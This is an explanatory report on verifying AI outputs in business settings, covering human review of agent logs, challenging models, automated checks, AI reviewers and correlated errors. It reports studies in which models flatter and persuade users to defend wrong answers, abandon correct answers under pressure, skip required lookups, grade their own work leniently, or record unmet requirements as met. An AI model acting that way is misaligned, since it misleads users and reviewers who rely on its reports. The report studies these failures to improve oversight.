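Review is harder with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching websites, copying figures and doing calculations. Agents usually log these steps so that a person can check them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

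In the first study, participants ran tasks with the agent and reviewed the results. One task was to work out how much a family with two children that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In the most common error, which happened six times, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. The log contained the information, but participants found it long and repetitive.

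The researchers then tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a "citation" display linked a written summary to screenshots, and a "specification" display listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each display was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Several participants wrote that they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. It often did, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong row of a table.

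For the last study, the researchers built an improved display around the specification and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the original, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 (77.1%) with the new display and 35 out of 48 (72.9%) with the original, which the researchers rightly describe as no meaningful difference.

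The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference of two judgments arose entirely because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

Speed and confidence did change. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 before. But participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. With so few people, both differences are uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement contributed to the higher confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so the display showed one even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement.

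Reviewers at a firm that adopted such a display would probably report, correctly, that checking had become quicker and easier, but their detection rate might not have changed. The list of assumptions still seems worth keeping, since participants liked it and some used it to find errors. An entry stating that the child's price is an estimate would have told the aquarium's visitors what they needed to know.

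### Asking the AI whether it is sure

A reviewer who doubts an answer will often question the AI about it. Researchers studied this at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, where consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes the study, which covered 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's outputs and logged 4,339 prompts. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. The 72 were probably the ones who challenged the model.)

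When consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it first produced more statistics and supporting detail. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same recommendation. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly talk of what "we" had found.

Questioning GPT-4 told the consultants very little about whether a figure was right, because it could defend a wrong figure as fluently as a right one. Questioning works better with colleagues, who often hesitate or go back to look when they can't support a figure. The study mainly describes what the model wrote, and doesn't establish how many consultants would have decided differently without the rhetoric. In an earlier experiment at BCG, led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in 2023, consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it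 wrong. Those who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. They may have been persuaded by the model or simply copied its answer.

Both results come from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Not all newer models defend their answers like this, and some have the opposite fault. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replied "You are wrong!" to models' answers, whether or not the answers were right.

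| Model | Right at first | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93 | 11 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 30 | 11 | 114 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 14 | 11 | 166 |

When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retracted 71% of its correct answers and Gemini 3 Pro only 8%, yet both models corrected the same number of wrong answers, 11. A reviewer who took a retraction by Sonnet 4.5 as confirmation of an error would usually have been mistaken.

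Politeness is no better as a signal. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on subjects such as health, law and finance. The models apologised, praised the user or otherwise expressed agreement in 85% of their replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. When they explicitly apologised, they still kept the claim 59% of the time. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of replies, far less often than in the other test, so a model's firmness evidently depends on the questions and the wording of the challenge. The figures don't show whether the claims the models kept were right or wrong.

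*Room to Reconsider* (November 2026) reports that how much a model can write before answering affects whether it gives in or corrects itself when challenged. If it has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no new information can help. But a reviewer using a firm's standard chat tool may not know how much the model can write before answering.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested ways to correct errors in fairly small models with public weights. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave 81 wrong answers that it repeated when Tran asked again. Asking several more times fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Stating the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. But stating a plausible wrong answer also led models to abandon many correct answers, so when a model like this agrees with a reviewer's correction, it may only be repeating what the reviewer said.

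Tran also gave the models a sentence retrieved from a reference text. A sentence containing the answer fixed 67% to 76% of these stubborn errors, while one without it fixed at most 12% by the main scoring method. The improvement came from the information, and a reviewer who has found the right page in the contract no longer needs the model's opinion of it. This fits the advice in Walsh's article to check facts outside the chat. The BCG study didn't test that advice, but the newer results give good reason to follow it.

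### Losing the ability to check

To check an answer outside the chat, a reviewer has to know how to do the work, and using AI may erode that knowledge. In their third experiment, Vicente and Matute switched the AI off after 60 samples and had everyone continue alone. On the kind of sample the AI had always got wrong, people who had used it without a warning made errors 24% of the time, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. The AI users had picked up its mistake in a session that lasted about 13 minutes.

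Those who had read the warning made errors 15% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. The warning may therefore have offered some protection here, though it did little while the AI was on. Learned errors would be a particular problem for a firm, because a reviewer who has absorbed an AI's mistakes will tend to miss the same mistakes.

People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who had fluent AI assistance felt they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. Carrasco found that preparing audit tests makes students better at reviewing them. Together, these findings suggest that reviewers should keep doing some of the work without AI, perhaps a few files each week. But the evidence comes mostly from short experiments. It makes a loss of skill plausible but doesn't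 show how quickly experienced professionals would lose theirs or how much practice would prevent it.

### Distrusting good advice

All these remedies aim to make reviewers accept less. Some reviewers already accept too little, like the auditors who discounted correct AI-supported advice in the experiments by Peecher and colleagues. *Study* (Moone, 2026), a University of Illinois article, reports the researchers' explanation that many experienced auditors feel they lack the AI skills audit firms now strongly emphasize, and discount the AI's advice to defend themselves against this feeling.

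To counter this, the researchers had some auditors write about their strongest skills before the task, which helped. In a second experiment, a third group wrote about their commute, to show how auditors behave when nobody has brought up their abilities. The researchers think many auditors may start out defensive, partly because their job trains them to look for problems. They suggest that firms call AI training "skill building" instead of "upskilling", which implies that staff aren't good enough.

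The experiments used good advice, so they counted any increase in reliance as an improvement and can't show whether a more confident auditor would also become more willing to accept bad advice from an AI. The Greek teachers give some reason for concern, since those who rated themselves highly on technology were among those influenced more by a harsh mark from the algorithm than by one from a colleague. A firm that wants to try the writing exercise should test it on a mixture of right and wrong AI advice, and check that its auditors accept more of the right advice without accepting more of the wrong advice.

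## What do automated checks catch, and what do they miss?

A firm can run an automated check on every output at very little cost per item. But each check tests one property, and a pass means only that the output has that property. The kinds of check below are ordered roughly by how certain their results are, starting with the most certain.

Suppose an AI system writes a one-page brief giving three companies' revenue, net income and operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue) for the quarter ended June 30, 2026. It takes the nine figures from the companies' reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and ends with a sentence on which company had the best quarter. Suppose also that Company A's revenue was $4,812 million, its operating income $722 million and its net income $560 million, so its operating margin was 15.0%.

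### Recomputing and reconciling

Recomputation repeats a calculation and compares the results. Here, software divides 722 by 4,812 and flags the brief if its stated margin isn't 15.0%. Reconciliation compares two numbers that should agree, such as the closing cash balance in a company's cash flow statement and the cash on its balance sheet. A mismatch shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. Numbers that agree can still be wrong. If the AI misread the revenue and calculated the margin from that figure, the revenue and margin would still be consistent with each other.

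*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) measured how many errors a program could find in financial statements by testing 15 accounting relationships. Panda took the statements of 43 large US companies and changed one number at a time by between 0.5% and 20%. The program caught 52.8% of the errors, including every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of the arithmetic errors within a statement and 14% of the inconsistencies between years. It raised no false alarms, because Panda had chosen relationships that held exactly in the unaltered statements.

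An error's size made almost no difference to whether the program caught it. The program caught even a 0.5% error in a relationship it tested, but missed a 20% error in one it didn't test. Size mattered only when Panda allowed a tolerance, as firms often do to avoid flagging rounding differences. The program caught 38.6% of the errors with a 1% tolerance and 21.5% with a 5% tolerance.

With more rules, covering 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. One of the added rules required capital expenditure to equal the total cash spent on investing, which is false for any company that also buys other businesses. More rules help only if the relationships hold in the data the program checks.

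### Looking the figure up

A lookup compares the output with an authoritative source, such as a company's filing, a bank statement or a court's database. Because it uses information from outside the output, it can catch errors that recomputation misses. The meaning of a pass depends on what the lookup has to match. In the table, the loose lookup checks only whether the number appears somewhere in the three filings, while the strict lookup also requires the right company, line and period.

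| Error in the brief | Loose lookup | Strict lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of 4,182, with two digits swapped | Caught | Caught |
| Revenue of 4,377, from the same quarter a year earlier | Missed | Caught |
| Revenue of 9,431, for six months instead of three | Missed | Caught |
| Company B's revenue given as Company A's | Missed | Caught |
| Nine correct figures and a misleading conclusion | Missed | Missed |

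The loose lookup misses the year-old figure and the six-month total because a quarterly report normally prints both next to the current quarter's figure. So a correct figure from the wrong period passes unless the software also checks the period.

Checking a margin takes both a lookup and a calculation, because the filing may not print it. If the AI calculated operating margin from net income instead of operating income, it would get 11.6% instead of 15.0%. To catch this, the software has to look up the operating income and recompute the margin, so someone must have specified the right formula.

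Lookups can't catch a misleading conclusion. Suppose the brief says Company A had the best quarter because it had the highest net income, but 200 million of that 560 million in income came from selling an office building. All nine figures are correct, so the brief passes every rule above. The firm could add a rule that flags large one-off gains, but it would catch only this kind of misleading conclusion.

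Automated checks of legal citations have a similar problem. A lookup can establish that a case exists, but not that it supports the argument or is still good law. AI models may not make those judgments well either. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found that models answering legal questions struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones. Medical models in the same study reliably benefited from verified sources.

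The source itself may also be wrong. Software usually reads SEC filings through machine-readable tags attached to each number, and Panda notes that tagging errors remain common.

### Limits and format rules

A limit rule flags a value outside a set range, such as an invoice above 50,000 dollars or an operating margin above 100%. A format rule tests whether a value has a valid form, and would catch "February 30, 2025", an example from *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026). A value that passes these rules is possible but may still be wrong. All the wrong revenues in the table would pass, since each is a plausible number in the usual format.

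Format rules sometimes catch errors by accident. When Panda changed numbers by a percentage, the result could be a figure such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, found all 62 errors in one test, partly by noticing the odd decimals. After Panda rounded the decimals away, the model found 79% of the errors. A firm that plants errors to measure its own checks should make sure that their formatting doesn't reveal them.

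### Formal logic checks against a written policy

Some rules are more complicated than a required range or format. A company's contract policy may have dozens of conditions and exceptions, written for lawyers to interpret. A formal logic check translates each condition into a precise rule that software can apply.

Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, built such a system at Fujitsu and tested it on non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep information secret. One rule flags a contract that allows a party more than ten days to confirm in writing the secrets it disclosed orally. The system breaks this rule into true-or-false questions: does the contract cover oral disclosures, does it require written confirmation, and is the deadline ten days or less? A language model answers each question from the text of the contract, and a logic program combines the answers. If the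 contract allows 30 days, the program reports a violation and shows the clause and the rule.

In the last step, the same answers always produce the same verdict. But the verdict is correct only if the formal rule matches what the policy means and the language model has read the contract correctly. The check covers only what the policy mentions, so a contract can pass even if the deal is a bad idea.

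Malik and colleagues tested the system on five contracts and 95 policy guidelines, a total of 475 decisions that the company's legal team had verified. The system was right in 93.4% of them, compared with 75.8% when the same language model, GPT-4.1, read the policy and the contract and gave a verdict. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 64 of the decisions were violations, so a program that approved everything would have scored 86.5%. The published scores imply that the system found about 54 of the 64 violations and wrongly flagged about 21 of the 411 compliant items. GPT-4.1 alone found about 47 violations and wrongly flagged about 98 compliant items.

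The system was also more consistent than GPT-4.1 alone. Over ten runs, it gave the same verdict every time on 97% of the decisions. GPT-4.1 was right on 76% of decisions in a single run but right all ten times on only 69%, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

The logic system's advantage may shrink as models improve. On a smaller set of 160 decisions, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 85.0% of the time from the raw policy text. The logic system was right 87.1% of the time with an older Claude model, a difference of about three decisions, and did better with GPT-4.1. Even if the accuracies converge, a firm can inspect and correct a written rule more easily than a model's judgment.

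Firms can already buy checks of this kind. *VERAFI* (2025) describes Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which turn written policies into formal rules. VERAFI itself puts such rules into the AI's instructions before it answers. That might prevent some errors, but it isn't a check because nothing tests the answer afterwards.

### Statistical anomaly detection

Anomaly detection compares an output with past data and flags it if it looks unusual. Suppose a supplier's monthly bills average $1,000 with a standard deviation of $50, and the firm flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average. If the AI misreads a $1,043 bill as $10,430, the check flags it because it falls outside the range of $850 to $1,150. The check would miss a misreading of $1,034, which is within that range.

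When an output passes, we know only that it resembles earlier ones. In the brief, the six-month revenue of 9,431 would stand out because it is about twice the usual figure, but the year-old revenue of 4,377 is the kind of number past data would predict, so it would pass. Repeated errors are even harder to catch. If the AI has coded a supplier's bills to the wrong account since January, by June the wrong account is the normal pattern, and the software might flag the first correct entry.

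A flag from anomaly detection is weak evidence of an error. If bill amounts follow a bell curve, about 27 in every 10,000 correct bills will fall more than three standard deviations from the mean, and real business data usually has more extreme values than that. The check would flag a company that doubled its revenue by buying a competitor as well as one whose six-month total the AI had copied by mistake. Anomaly detection is therefore most useful for choosing which outputs a person should read first.

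### AI reviewers and how hard they look

An AI reviewer is a model that reads the output, usually with a list of criteria, and returns a verdict, a score or a corrected version. It is the only automated check here that could flag a problem with the brief's conclusion about Company A. A pass means only that one model with one set of instructions reported no problem.

The reviewer may not even have looked up the figures. The AI drafts in *Counting the Bandages* were briefs like the one above, each with nine figures from real filings, so nine lookups were enough to check every figure in a draft. In another of its experiments, 30% of the drafts contained a deliberately planted error. The reviewer, again Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked the same 40 drafts twice, once after being told the true error rate and once after being told it was 3%.

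With the true rate, the reviewer made at least one lookup in every review and let no wrong figure through. With the false rate, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups out of a possible nine, and none at all in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, or about three-quarters of the 30% that contained an error. Based on the times given in the reviewer's instructions, skipping lookups saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later trouble.

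All the errors that escaped were in lines the reviewer had not looked up. A warning did not help much. In a third version, the instructions gave the false 3% rate but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures still escaped in 17.5% of the briefs.

The experiment tested only one model, so other reviewers may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a firm should require the reviewer to look up every figure and should keep claims about the drafter's accuracy out of the reviewer's instructions. The paper mentions a study of code review in which removing misleading information restored detection, but warning against it did not.

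Earlier verdicts can also influence an AI reviewer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the models saw a note with a made-up previous score, picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight gave lower scores on average when they saw the note, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

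The next test used real business data that people had labelled. When the reviewer was shown an earlier, wrong label, it missed 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made and changed 10% of its correct judgments to the wrong label. Telling it to disregard the earlier label did not reduce the overall effect, although it somewhat improved accuracy on the business data. People who see an AI's answer before forming their own are affected in a similar way, but the problem is easier to fix in automated checking because software can withhold the earlier label.

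### AI reviewers on financial documents

On financial work, AI reviewers often find many errors but raise too many false alarms. He et al. planted 4,123 errors in 973 mostly Chinese documents, including research reports and contracts. They compared human experts with several models, of which GPT-4o did best. Reviewers got credit for finding an error only if they also named its type correctly.

| Kind of error | Experts: errors found | Experts: flags that were right | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: flags that were right |
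|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, such as an impossible date | 61% | 83% | 79% | 39% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 45% | 85% | 52% | 43% |
| Financial reasoning, such as text that contradicts a table | 44% | 85% | 57% | 28% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every kind. But the average document had about four errors, and GPT-4o raised about seven flags, fewer than three of which were correct. GPT-4o is now an old model. The test may have favored it, because He and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the errors and to screen them before experts verified them.

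Newer models were no better at avoiding false alarms in Panda's test. Fourteen models received the same checklist and 105 sets of statements, of which 43 were clean. Nine flagged at least 95% of the clean sets. Seven of those, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every clean set, so their 100% detection rate doesn't show that they could tell clean sets from the rest.

Their arithmetic was usually right. In Cisco's statements, GPT-4.1 added up cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got 18.2 billion dollars, and flagged a mismatch with the stated total of 35.0 billion for current assets. The difference was assets that the simplified statements did not list. The program with 30 rules made the same mistake. The checklist may have contributed to it by describing simplified relationships, so a better prompt might well reduce the false alarms.

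Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, with no false alarms on the 43 clean statements, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged all of them. A firm therefore needs to retest its AI reviewer when the supplier updates the model.

Detecting an error is also easier than diagnosing it. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4 was good at noticing when a company's statements disagreed with its transactions, but identified the type of error only about half the time, so someone still has to work out what to correct.

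### AI reviewers on legal work

On legal work, the results depend heavily on whether there is an agreed answer, and a firm reviewing a new legal opinion has no official answer to compare it with. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an AI reviewer's verdicts with human ones on statute questions that had official answers, and the two agreed 88.3% of the time. The published figures imply that the AI reviewer caught 97% of the wrong answers and wrongly rejected 15% of the right ones, sometimes because they were not specific enough.

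Long legal arguments are harder to judge, even for people. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), five legal experts graded 45 solutions to German exam cases. Three of the five scored each solution without knowing who had written it. On average, the highest and lowest scores for the same solution differed by 23.9 points out of 100. Scores from an AI reviewer, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated fairly well with the average human score (0.76).

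Nagl and colleagues tested whether the AI reviewer could replace a human grader, using the case author's score as the standard. The reviewer matched three of the five human graders on human-written solutions but none on AI-written ones. There were only 15 AI-written solutions, but AI-written work is what a firm would want the reviewer to check. An AI reviewer tested only on work by a firm's staff may do worse on the output of the firm's AI system.

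*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar result from a Polish exam for members of a public procurement appeals board. GPT-4o was given the criteria and the correct legal analysis, then graded answers written by AI models. It gave higher scores than the official committee did and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had listed. Again, the model is old, but the direction of the error matters because an over-generous reviewer lets bad work through.

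### Bias towards a model's own output

Models tend to be too generous when they review their own work. This matters because firms may be tempted to have the model that wrote a report also review it, since they already pay for it. The bias is hard to measure because when a model prefers its own answer, that answer might actually be better.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using tasks that software can mark objectively, such as writing a text without commas or code that passes a test. They measured how often the reviewing model marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it. Some models were more than 50% more likely to make this mistake when the output was their own. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to make it for its own output than for that of unrelated models.

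GPT-5 was also the most accurate reviewer in that coding test, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A reviewer can therefore be very accurate on average while being far too lenient about its own mistakes. Not every model showed the bias, and on the instruction-following task it was statistically clear for only two of the 12. Using a panel of models from different companies reduced the bias without removing it.

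Hiding who wrote the output does little to stop a model from favouring its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside models ranked them, even though it wasn't told which were its own. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias. The models seem to favour a style or way of reasoning that they share with the output. Using another model from the same family may not be enough, since Pombal and colleagues found similar favouritism there. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that reviewers favour models that behave like them. Two models may also miss the same errors, which limits what a second check adds.

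### What the reviewer needs from people

Having experts write the criteria is part of the remedy. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made AI reviewers about 27% more accurate on one benchmark. When the same model wrote the criteria and did the scoring, it inflated the scores.

Expert criteria take time, though. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), experts in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which included writing it, listing 15 to 60 criteria and marking three AI reports. Running an AI reviewer on about half of the 7,347 judgments cost 41 dollars with the best model, or roughly a cent per judgment. That model scored 78.2% on a measure that rewards agreement with the experts and penalises bias towards particular models. Making models reason for longer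 did not reliably help, because it tended to increase both the agreement and the bias. Most of the cost of an AI reviewer is therefore in deciding what it should look for, which is worthwhile when a firm produces the same kind of report many times.

Even with good criteria, an LLM reviewer's scores can depend on how the prompt is written. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that small changes, such as listing the criteria in another order, could change the score for the same response. A firm should therefore settle on a prompt before it measures the reviewer's performance.

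Tools can make an AI reviewer less dependent on its own reading. The reviewer in *FrontierFinance* (2026) works from expert criteria and can search SEC filings and read spreadsheets, so it can look up and recompute figures and use judgment only for the rest. For high-risk financial uses, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating an AI reviewer against cases that people have rated and having experts check it periodically.

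### How the three compare

An AI reviewer can be cheap and still not be worth using. In one part of *Counting the Bandages*, a small model wrote 20 briefs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked every line. Sonnet found nothing to correct because the briefs had no errors. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

Unlike software, an expert can also sign off a brief, explain the decision and face consequences for carelessness. If an automated check passes a wrong figure, responsibility has to fall on the people who designed the check or decided to rely on it. If the check is a rule, they can at least point to the condition that failed. An AI reviewer's verdict may change from one run to the next, which makes it harder to find out later why an error got through.

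| | Expert review | Rule-based checks | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Anything the expert understands, but often only a sample of outputs | Every output, but only the properties someone wrote a rule for | Every output, including its reasoning and conclusions |
| Consistency | Varies between experts and with workload | Same result every time from the same inputs | Varies with the model, the prompt and sometimes the run |
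| Cost | Minutes to hours of skilled time per output | Close to nothing per output, plus writing and updating the rules | Often cents per output, plus writing criteria and testing the reviewer |
| Errors found | About 60% in spreadsheet experiments, 44% to 61% in financial documents | Nearly all errors that break a rule, and none of the others; 53% in Panda's test | From about half to nearly all, sometimes with false alarms on every clean document |
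| Typical failure | Accepts a plausible error or overlooks an omission | Passes a correct figure used in the wrong way | Skips the check, flags correct work or favours its own output |
| Who can be held responsible | The expert and the firm | The firm, through whoever wrote or approved the rule | The firm, through whoever chose the model and its instructions |

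## When does a second check add protection?

Experts, rules and AI reviewers all miss errors, so firms often use two checks in a row. The second check adds more protection when it has a higher detection rate and when it tends to miss different errors from the first.

### The arithmetic of two checks

In the invoice example, the AI system got 200 invoices wrong and the reviewer missed 20% of them, leaving 40 errors. Suppose a second reviewer also misses 20% of errors. If the two checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one reviewer doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, the second reviewer misses 8 of the remaining 40, which is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of the original 200.

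More errors escape if the misses tend to coincide. Correlation measures how strongly they do: it is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. If the checks miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the errors, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{share missed by both} = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If both checks miss 20% of errors, the square root is 0.16. With a correlation of 0.5, the share of errors that both checks miss is $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 12\%$, or 24 errors.

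| Correlation between misses | Share missed by both | Escaped errors (of 200) | Found by the second check (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 16 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 24 | 16 |
| 1 | 20% | 40 | 0 |

In every row, the second reviewer would find 80% of the errors if tested alone. The firm therefore can't determine how well the reviewers work as a pair from separate tests of each one.

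The second check also costs more per error caught. Suppose the second reviewer works at the first one's pace and reads only the 9,350 invoices that the first one passed. That costs about 7,900 dollars, including the time spent on about 470 new false alarms. Each error the second reviewer catches then costs about 250 dollars if the checks are independent and about 490 dollars if the correlation is 0.5, compared with 55 dollars for the first reviewer.

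Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose 100 of the 200 errors are mechanical and 100 are conceptual, and each reviewer finds all the mechanical ones but misses 40% of the conceptual ones. Each still misses 20% overall, but both reviewers now miss 16 of the same errors, a correlation of 0.25. Something like this probably happened to Panko's students, who found 63% of the spreadsheet errors when working alone. Three people with independent misses would have found 95% together, but the groups of three found 83%.

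Two reviewers' misses can also be negatively correlated, which gives more protection than independence. If errors are half mechanical and half conceptual, and one reviewer misses 40% of the mechanical ones and none of the conceptual ones while the other does the reverse, each misses 20% of all errors but together they catch them all. If their misses were independent, 4% of errors would get past both.

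### Different models, same mistakes

A model that checks its own draft is likely to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, and it also tends to judge its own work leniently. Using a checker from another company helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so using more accurate models won't necessarily make one a better check on the other. When one model graded the others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked a wrong answer as right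 whenever it shared the mistake.

The overlap was larger on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A firm could instead have a lawyer review every question on which the 15 models disagree. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a wrong answer would go unreviewed on at most 1.6% of them. But 15 models will disagree often, so the lawyer would have a lot to read.

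Correlations like the one in the formula come from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that level, about 20 of the 200 wrong invoices would escape a pair of checks, compared with 8 if they were independent. Kohli also calculates how many independent votes a panel of $k$ models is worth:

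$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

Pairs of models from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs (0.44 against 0.39). The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be disputes about wording, since the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people chose. But even on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models together were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

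People seem to differ from each other more than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human judgments on the same sentences were equivalent to four to six independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models when they forecast events, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These correlations are between the sizes of forecasting errors, so they can't be used directly in the formula for misses, but they suggest that a person is a better second check on a model than another model is.

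### What a separate source adds

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured misses directly by planting wrong numbers or names in short factual claims and having three small models judge each claim from memory. The correlation between the models' misses was 0.40 for wrong numbers and 0.37 for wrong names. On claims that a stronger model could tell were false, all three models accepted the same wrong number about 3 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent, and the same wrong name about 18 times as often.

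If a firm has a person check only the outputs on which its AI reviewers disagree, errors that all the reviewers accept go unchecked. In Zhou and Lin's test, all three models accepted 20% of the wrong-number claims, so a person who resolved every disagreement correctly would still have missed them.

The same three models did far better when they could check each claim against a trusted reference text. With the references, none of the false claims with planted numbers or names got past all three. On a harder set of 190 false scientific claims, 10 got past all three models without references and none did with them, although the models' misses were still somewhat correlated.

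References did not help the models catch every kind of error. When false claims contradicted themselves, the models accepted 14% of them with references and about 1% without. Part of the difference is that the models were stricter about everything without references, and also rejected nearly half of the true claims. Comparing a claim with a source is a different task from checking whether it makes sense, and a model doing the first can fail to do the second.

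A shared source can also make two good checks fail together. If the firm's supplier list has the wrong tax treatment for a supplier, an AI system that reads the list will miscode the invoice, and both a lookup against the list and a bookkeeper who consults it will pass the error. Adding more checks won't help until one of them uses a different source, such as the supplier's registration certificate.

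### When the second checker sees the first verdict

An earlier verdict can make the second check less thorough, especially if the verdict is reassuring. *Trusting the Tool* tested this on AI models that look for security flaws in code. Each model received the code with notes in the style of a code-scanning program. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing one was missing.

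False assurances cut the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model set-ups. The models typically responded to an alarm by looking for the supposedly missing safety check and finding it, whereas an assurance gave them a reason to stop looking. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. But when the researchers asked it to verify each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, nearly the same share as for false alarms (79%), so it had been able to catch most of them but had not checked.

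The researchers then tried to get the models to check the assurances. Rewording them as claims to be verified raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain shrank to about 8 points on new code and could have been chance. When deepseek-chat checked the notes in a separate step and was then shown which ones were false, its accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance. Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes did little against false assurances, perhaps because it could still change its answer afterwards.

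A message that an invoice has "passed automated validation" is this kind of assurance. The firm can report flags without reporting passes.

People react less consistently. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected the boards. The robot's marks were correct until the last part of the experiment, when it left five defects unmarked. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards and reported a lot of effort, so the students who worked after the robot had apparently looked at some defects without noticing them. A firm would not have detected this problem by monitoring how long its reviewers spent on each item.

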